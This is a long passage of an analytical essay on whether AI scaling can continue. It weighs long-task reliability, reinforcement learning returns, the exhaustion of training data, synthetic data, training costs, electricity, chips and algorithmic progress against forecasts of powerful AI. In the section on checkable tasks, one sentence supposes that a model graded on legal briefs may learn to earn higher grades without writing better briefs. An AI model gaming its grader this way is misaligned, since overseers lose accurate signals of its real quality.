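| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
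| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A difference of about 0.04 percentage points would be enough to explain why GPT-5 went five times as far as Claude 4 Sonnet.

The steps are not independent, though. The best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have lasted 69. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones the researchers had written, and found two reasons for the decline. First, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so a longer record reduced accuracy by itself. Second, accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model that sees its own errors becomes more likely to make others. Models with more than 200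 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning.

Ord proposed that AI agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. If so, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete 89% of its ten-minute tasks. On his essay page, *Writing*, he reports a later finding by Gus Hamilton that agents do better on long tasks than this model predicts and worse on short ones. A growing time horizon may therefore overstate how reliable agents have become at short tasks.

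The formula also leaves out that agents can notice and correct mistakes, and that steps differ in difficulty. If one step of a research project requires an idea the system cannot come up with, the project fails no matter how accurately the system does the rest. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their result is good evidence that single-step tests can hide large gains, but weaker evidence that more scale will supply the other abilities long projects require.

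### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have also used compute in two other ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The other is letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more inference compute. Both were central to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

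Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's published charts. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score about half as much, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. A chart for o1 and its successor o3 supports this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

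Ord also estimated how much more compute would match the 100-fold increase in pre-training (the initial training on next-token prediction) between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. Two earlier studies suggest that it takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, he estimated that it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning may need so much more partly because a long chain of reasoning sometimes receives only a single verdict of right or wrong, while next-token prediction provides feedback on every token.

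Ord calls the million-fold figure an educated guess. One of the two studies he based it on dealt with board games, and he had training curves from only one company and one kind of test. He also inferred the amount of reinforcement learning used to train GPT-5 partly from the pattern he was testing. The claim that reinforcement learning scales worse than inference is better supported than the exact ratio.

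Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to the cost of training at first, because developers had used so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, which xAI's launch presentation suggested was true of Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that reinforcement learning had already grown about a million-fold while no more than doubling the cost of training. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this inexpensive growth ended. In his summary of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he concludes that this "lengthens timelines".

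Models have continued to improve since then, but the companies do not publish how much of the gain came from each kind of compute, so the improvement does not settle whether he was right about reinforcement learning.

The drawback of longer reasoning is that the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model. According to *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old child can do in a couple of minutes. This weakens Dung's point that a developer could run a huge number of copies of an AI. If the AI needs 100 times the usual reasoning to be dangerously capable, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

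### Whether a new method escapes the curve

A new method could lower the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, or it could raise the exponents, so that each further increase in compute improves performance more. Only raising the exponents makes returns diminish more slowly.

Most measured progress seems to be of the first kind. Diffusion language models, for instance, refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the best model size and amount of training text grow with compute at rates similar to ordinary models', though diffusion models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the Chinchilla law recommends.

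Hoffmann and colleagues urge researchers to look for higher exponents, and suggest on theoretical grounds that α and β might reach about one half. If they did, halving the avoidable loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 90 times, but returns would still diminish.

Switching to a new method can postpone diminishing returns, as reinforcement learning shows. Developers start with so little compute on the new method that they can multiply it many times at little expense, and for a while progress looks cheap again. After that, they need another method. Kurzweil would expect one to arrive, but the scaling laws don't guarantee that it will arrive in time.

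Researchers looking for an alternative to scaling disagree about how urgently one is needed. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks the age of scaling ended in 2025 and the field has returned to an age of research. Yann LeCun, who has left Meta to found his own company, has long held that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. He favours systems that learn an abstract model of the world and use it to predict the effects of their actions. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

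Human learning shows that much more efficient methods are possible. A teenager in Florida can learn to drive with 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Ord suggests that if someone discovered a method with far better returns, developers could immediately run it in data centres built for the inefficient methods, and capabilities might jump. The date of such a discovery can't be predicted from scaling curves. A forecast of AGI by 2030 therefore has to rely mainly on methods whose returns are already known to be poor, while Dung's first premise allows until 2100 for a better method to appear.

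## Whether training data will run out

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models need more text. At this ratio, if training compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text has to double every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by only 3% a year. Critics conclude that scaling must stall once developers have used up the text people have written.

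### How much text there is

The usual estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the institute Epoch AI (2024). They started with the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

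"Will we run out of data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens of text, then adjusts that figure for quality and repetition. It estimates that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, which the paper treats as multiplying the stock by three to five. For example, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is 306 trillion. The final estimate is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

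The 300 trillion token figure already includes repetition, so the amount of distinct, useful text is probably nearer 100 trillion tokens. Anyone who argues that repeating data would extend the 300 trillion is partly counting repetition twice.

The estimate has changed a lot before. The 2022 version of the study put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can usefully train on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

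### When developers would use it up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and weighted them equally. One projection extends the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other is based on how much text a compute-optimal run would need, given forecasts of training compute. In the combined projection, demand reaches the total stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

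The second method is easy to reproduce. At six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens D for a compute budget C is:

D = √(20 · C / 6)

For example, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 41 trillion tokens. A run that needs all 300 trillion would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 54 times as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that scale in just under three years.

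Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, had about ten times the usual number of tokens per parameter. This practice, called overtraining, uses up the stock sooner:

| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute that uses up 300 trillion tokens | Increase over 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
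| 20 | 41 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 54-fold |
| 100 | 91 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 11-fold |
| 200 | 129 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.4-fold |

Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used the whole stock of text. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the study, said that developers who reach the limit "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore", according to Fortune (2024). They could still make models larger without adding text, though this would be less efficient. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to those from up to 100 times more compute in normal scaling, before performance levels off.

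That calculation uses the Chinchilla formula, in which a shortage of text hurts a large model's performance no more than a small one's. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the harm grows with model size. The hundredfold figure may therefore be too high.

### What has happened since

In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that the world had reached "peak data". Elon Musk later claimed that AI training had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports both claims and rejects them.

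Reported training set sizes have grown since then, but more slowly than the forecast assumed. Llama 3 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, up from about 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). *CypherTurn* (2026) lists 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a training set the size of Llama 3's would have reached about 77 trillion tokens by then.

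GLM-5's training set is a little under a tenth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from that size, they would use up the stock in late 2028. At the slower pace between Llama 3 and GLM-5, about 1.4-fold a year, it would take until 2033. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the leading American companies do not publish the size of their training sets. The projected exhaustion window has begun, but the public figures do not show that any developer has run out of data.

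Some people close to the industry think the data shortage has begun. In *A Stargate for Data*, the newsletter writer willdepue argues that data is replacing compute as the scarce resource for AI laboratories. He expects the shortage to determine how fast AI automates the economy, but he still thinks present methods are enough to automate most knowledge work.

### Repeating the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text for several passes, called epochs. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how repetition affects performance. One model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

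They described the falling value of repeated text with this formula:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. They estimated R\* at about 15, which gives:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
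| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Repeating training data is nearly as useful as adding new data for the first few passes, but adds almost nothing after about 40. Too many passes also cause overfitting, in which the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but left it out of their formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put it in. The simplest version of their law takes the Chinchilla formula, counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and adds a penalty:

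penalty = P · R · N / U

N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. The penalty rises with every pass and is worse for a large model trained on little text. Lovelace and colleagues' more detailed version fits better and reverses some of the earlier advice. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended spending extra compute mainly on more passes. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed budget, their law led to a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. Lovelace and colleagues' law led to a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes, which reached 17.7.

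Developers can also make overfitting less likely with weight decay, a standard technique. It pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, so the model keeps only patterns that help it repeatedly. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how far such techniques could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, loss eventually rose as they added passes or parameters. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards a limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered it further. By extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimated that the combined method needs 5.17 times less text than the ordinary one. They also trained a single small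 model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the final model need not be enormous.

Other groups report gains of different sizes. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the training text, which made memorising harder. They found that adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a post on qlabs.sh, claims a tenfold gain from averaging models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens.

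Some apparent gains disappear under a fairer comparison. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that diffusion language models learn better from repeated text than ordinary autoregressive models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced that advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model against 3.88 for an autoregressive one. When they trained both with strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the autoregressive model's was 3.42. Most of the original advantage had come from poor settings in the autoregressive model.

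These experiments are strong evidence that present methods don't extract everything they could from a text. But they used a few hundred million tokens, about a millionth of the whole stock, and nobody has shown publicly that the gains hold at the scale of the full stock. Even if they do, they are one-off gains, so when demand doubles every year, a fivefold saving postpones the shortage by only a little over two years.

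### Synthetic text and model collapse

AI systems can produce far more text than people do. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than GLM-5's entire training set. The dispute is over whether a model can learn anything from such text.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that when models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, their output resembles the original human text less and less, a process now known as model collapse. For example, suppose a turn of phrase occurs in one passage in a thousand, and a developer trains a new model on a thousand passages written by the old one. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, the phrase is missing from the new model's training data and from the data of later models trained on its output. Rare material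 disappears first, and each generation's output is more uniform than the last.

The result depends on replacing human text with synthetic text. If the developer keeps the original passages and adds synthetic ones, the phrase stays in the training set. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text, or making the synthetic text more varied, reduced the damage. Synthetic text has also been useful for training. According to kube-dojo, the 2023 model phi-1 learned to program well from artificial textbooks and exercises.

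Model collapse is a good reason not to train on unfiltered AI output, but it gives little reason to expect all synthetic data to fail. The harder problem is finding a source of new information. A model can rephrase what it knows, fill in missing steps or write exercises about it, and another model may learn more easily from the result, but this adds no facts about the world that weren't in the original text. To go beyond that text, the developer needs some way to tell good output from bad.

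### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that there are 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. They conclude that this is too little to prevent a shortage. Adding all of it to the effective stock of text would make the total 6.5 times as large. If demand doubled each year, this would delay the shortage by less than three years.

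The number of tokens a film yields depends heavily on how much detail a developer encodes for each second of video, but the extra tokens are not necessarily useful. Training on an even mix of text and another medium can improve a model's performance on both, but researchers do not yet know how much a model learns about, say, legal reasoning from training on video. They are equally uncertain about what models learn from scientific records such as genome sequences, which are even more plentiful.

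Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues think that training on all of this data would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will get access to it, because using it would seriously violate people's privacy and rival companies control different parts of it.

Developers can also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a poor way to replace text from the web, but it can make sense for small amounts of expert material. According to willdepue, AI companies already spend about $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers, and he expects the figure to pass $100 billion by 2030.

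### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning avoids much of the problem because it needs tasks and a way to check the answers, but no human solutions. A computer can run tests on a program or verify each step of a formal proof. The model then trains on its own attempts that pass, and these checks are more reliable than having it grade its own work. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to prove theorems from synthetic examples alone.

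Developers can also run short of training tasks. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, or on none, all its attempts get the same score, which gives no information about which reasoning was better. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves. In willdepue's view, laboratories are quickly running out of hard tasks, and human experts now write a large share of the new ones.

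The method works least well where checking is slow, expensive or a matter of judgement. A company may wait years to learn whether its strategy was sound, and even then it cannot easily tell whether the strategy or luck was responsible for the outcome. Testing a new drug requires clinical trials. A legal brief has no answer key, so an expert or another AI has to grade it, and the model may learn to get higher grades without writing better briefs. Villalobos and colleagues consider it unclear whether synthetic data's success in mathematics, programming and games will carry over to fields like these.

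A commenter on *A Stargate for Data* hoped that simulations of biological systems could supply the missing data, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a cell well enough until they understand it. In such fields, the supply of data depends on how fast people or machines can run experiments.

The data argument is therefore strongest against forecasts of AGI by 2030, because AGI would have to cover areas where good data is scarce and feedback is slow. It is weaker against Dung's first premise, because one of the sources of power he lists is hacking, which is easy to check by seeing whether an attack gains access to a test system. But military strategy, which he also lists, gives much slower feedback.

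### Whether human text sets a ceiling at human ability

A related worry is that even with unlimited text, language models might level off at about the ability of the people who wrote it, because the models learn to predict what people write.

Dung replies in a footnote that language models already have advantages over humans, such as faster processing and a larger working memory. A system that learned to reason from human text and also had these advantages should be able to reason better than humans. He adds that developers increasingly train models on images and other material as well as text.

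Speed and memory alone are weak grounds for rejecting a strict ceiling at human ability. A person who thinks ten times as fast finishes sooner but may still never have the idea a problem requires. A better reason is that one model learns from specialists in every field and can combine knowledge that no single person has. Text also records results that its writers could not have predicted, such as the outcome of an experiment, so a perfect predictor would have to know more than they did when they began. AlphaZero, which trained on no human games, became stronger than any human player because its feedback came from winning and losing.

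A limit on what models can know is more plausible than a limit on how well they can reason, because no amount of reading can reveal the result of a measurement that nobody has made. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from its own observations and experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world.

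## Rising training costs and physical limits on compute

A developer with unlimited data would still have to pay for the chips and electricity to train on it. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Chips deliver only about 30% more computation per dollar each year, so most of that growth has to come from higher spending. The world economy grows by a few percent a year. Critics conclude that AI spending will soon be so large a share of the economy that it can grow no faster than the economy does, and that progress will then slow.

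### What training costs

A detailed historical estimate comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They selected 41 models that each ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. A developer can reuse its chips after a training run, so they charged each run only for the value the chips lost while it lasted. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear, which gives:

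cost of a run ≈ value of the chips at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

For example, a run that occupies $100 million worth of chips for three months costs about $8 million, plus electricity.

By this method, the cost of a leading training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Cottier and colleagues' estimates from cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, so the growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any one model.

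They also estimated the full cost of developing four models, including experiments and staff. Electricity made up only 2–6% of the total. So if power limits AI, it is more likely to be because developers can't get enough electricity than because they can't afford it.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost around $500 million. The trend from Cottier and colleagues implies about $300 million for that date, though the two estimates may not include the same costs. Grok 4 is also the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

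Developers now spend most of their compute budgets on experiments and serving users, and only a small part on final training runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. None of these figures comes from audited accounts.

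### How long spending can keep growing

Suppose that world output is $110 trillion and grows 3% a year. If a cost starts at C dollars and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches 1% of world output after:

years = ln(1.1 trillion / C) / ln(g / 1.03)

| Cost | Starting level | Yearly growth | Years to reach 1% of world output | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $1 billion (2027) | 2.4-fold | 8.3 | 11.0 |
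| OpenAI's compute | $50 billion (2026) | 3-fold | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic's compute | $40 billion (2026) | 4-fold | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| All capital spending on AI | $1 trillion (2026) | 1.7-fold | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The last row uses an estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts capital spending on AI at almost 1% of world output in 2026. The growth rate is that of the largest cloud companies. The 1% ceiling is arbitrary, but one ten times as high would postpone the limit by less than five years in every case.

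The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the rest of the industry for a while, because the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the top two start with a 20% share of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry's capital spending more than doubled every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

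Progress could continue after that point, because companies could keep buying chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had. If spending stayed at a fixed share of world output and chips still delivered 30% more compute per dollar each year, compute would grow by about 34% a year, almost the same as the 36% in the projection Dung uses to support his first premise. The cost argument is therefore a serious objection to extending recent growth far into the 2030s, but it hardly affects Dung's argument if chips keep improving.

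### The end of Moore's law

Thorstad doubts that chips will keep improving as fast as they have. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy, and too much energy overheats the circuit. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and smaller ones are harder to make and control, partly because of quantum effects. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended.

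He concludes more generally that any way of improving AI will eventually be limited by scarce resources and the laws of physics. Researchers may find ways around a particular limit, but he expects growth to slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards too.

This argument only weakly challenges forecasts for the next few years, because better chips account for only a small part of recent growth. If chips stopped improving and spending kept tripling every year, compute would still triple instead of roughly quadrupling. Some of the improvement also comes from changes other than smaller transistors, such as developers switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training, which roughly doubles the calculations a chip can do per second. That source will run out too, since developers can halve the precision only three more times before reaching a single bit.

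Over a longer period, the price of computation matters enormously. If spending stayed at a fixed share of world output, 75 years of 30% annual improvement in chips would increase compute about three-billion-fold. With no improvement, compute would grow only as fast as the economy, about ninefold. Thorstad's point about physics is therefore more damaging to a compute projection for 2100 than to one for 2030, while most of the other objections are more damaging to the projection for 2030. But a projection to 2100 leaves decades for a different kind of hardware to replace today's chips, and the end of Moore's law is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

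### Electricity

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. At that rate, a training run by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. The report considered three physical limits as well as data.

| Limit | Largest training run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
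|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips with a power capacity of about 27 megawatts. The training run projected for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower numerical precision to double the efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 gigawatts. All American data centres were using about 20 gigawatts.

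Building power plants for the chips would be affordable, at about 40% of the chips' cost by 2030, but time is a bigger problem. A gas or solar plant can be ready in under two years, but a new transmission line typically takes about ten, and new plants in the United States were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

Data centres have grown quickly since then. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts, already within the 1 to 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI had considered likely for a single site by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

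Electricity has not stopped the trend so far. But a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so six gigawatts would cost about $230 billion. Local opposition is also growing. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### Chips and memory

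In 2024, chip factories could produce enough processors, but there were shortages of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit, and of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 chips or their equivalent. It assumed one company could get at most about a fifth of world production, so the world would have to produce about 100 million of them by 2030.

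By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of a total of roughly 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier. The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, well ahead of the date in the 2024 study. The growth rate was higher in 2023, at about 6-fold, and there are some signs that it has fallen further since 2024, though they are not statistically significant.

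Even so, supply is not keeping up with demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not get enough compute. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

These shortages are weak evidence that growth is ending. Prices can rise because supply has stalled or because demand has jumped, and supply was still growing quickly. A shortage can still slow research, because chips being used to answer customers' questions are not available for training.

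### Delays within a training run

Spreading a training run over more chips makes it faster only up to a point. The chips can process all the text in a batch at once, but they have to finish that batch and update the model before starting the next. Within a batch, the calculation also has to pass through the model's layers in order.

Epoch AI estimated that each layer adds a delay of at least 120 microseconds per batch, however many chips share the work. A model with 1,000 layers would need at least 0.12 seconds per batch, so a nine-month run would have time for at most about 200 million batches. With 60 million tokens per batch, reportedly the largest batch size used for GPT-4, the run could process 12 quadrillion tokens, enough for about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP of training.

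That is 200 times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030. Communication between more distant chips would add delays and lower the limit, while larger batches or a better network layout would raise it. Either way, shortages of power and chips are likely to constrain training long before these delays do.

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training compute could technically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Owen (2025), in Epoch's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, also judged that developers could overcome the obstacles. Figures for power and chips up to November 2026 broadly support both conclusions. However, the 2024 study went only to 2030, and a 10,000-fold increase over the following six years would need far more power than anyone has planned.

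### How much better algorithms help

A developer that can't buy more compute can still use what it has more efficiently. Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with 1/44 of the training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a faster rate for image classification, with the compute needed halving every nine months, or a gain of 2.5-fold a year. For language models, Ord uses threefold a year and Genewein three- to sixfold.

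It is uncertain how much of this improvement would continue if compute grew more slowly. In the study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues discussed earlier, changes that help at any scale of training contributed a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year.

Suppose spending levels off as a share of world output, so that compute grows by 34% a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute still quadruples every year, and the slowdown in spending hardly matters. If they improve by only 9% a year, effective compute grows by less than 50% a year. The strength of the cost argument therefore depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers have not been able to estimate precisely.

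### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

Prices are another measure of efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running AI models on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. They then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell among the models that offered the best performance for their price.

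| Test | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The software result is so uncertain that it is consistent with no progress at all. Part of the fall comes from competition and better hardware. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open models, which sell at close to cost because any company can run them, and then adjusted for improvements in hardware. This left a gain from algorithms of about 3-fold a year.

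Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI gives a range of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because newer models use more tokens per question, which comparisons of price per token don't account for. The rate also varied with performance in their data, where the price of the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year but the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

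Over the same period, running whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science test, about half of the measured progress accompanied higher spending per run. In mathematics and software, progress was nearly as fast on a fixed budget. The yearly cost increases are rough estimates because each test had only five to seven record-holders.

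These results support the critics' claim that each advance at the frontier costs more than the last, but they also show that high prices may not last long. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three to four years. An AI that is at first too expensive to threaten anyone could soon become affordable.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

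Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that this seemed to support headlines announcing the end of scaling.

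Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New techniques then made post-training effective enough for a model to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model using the new techniques, with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, could match an older one with $200 million and $2 million.

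OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training tasks, and it faced competitive pressure to release something soon. Josh You of Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI was alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

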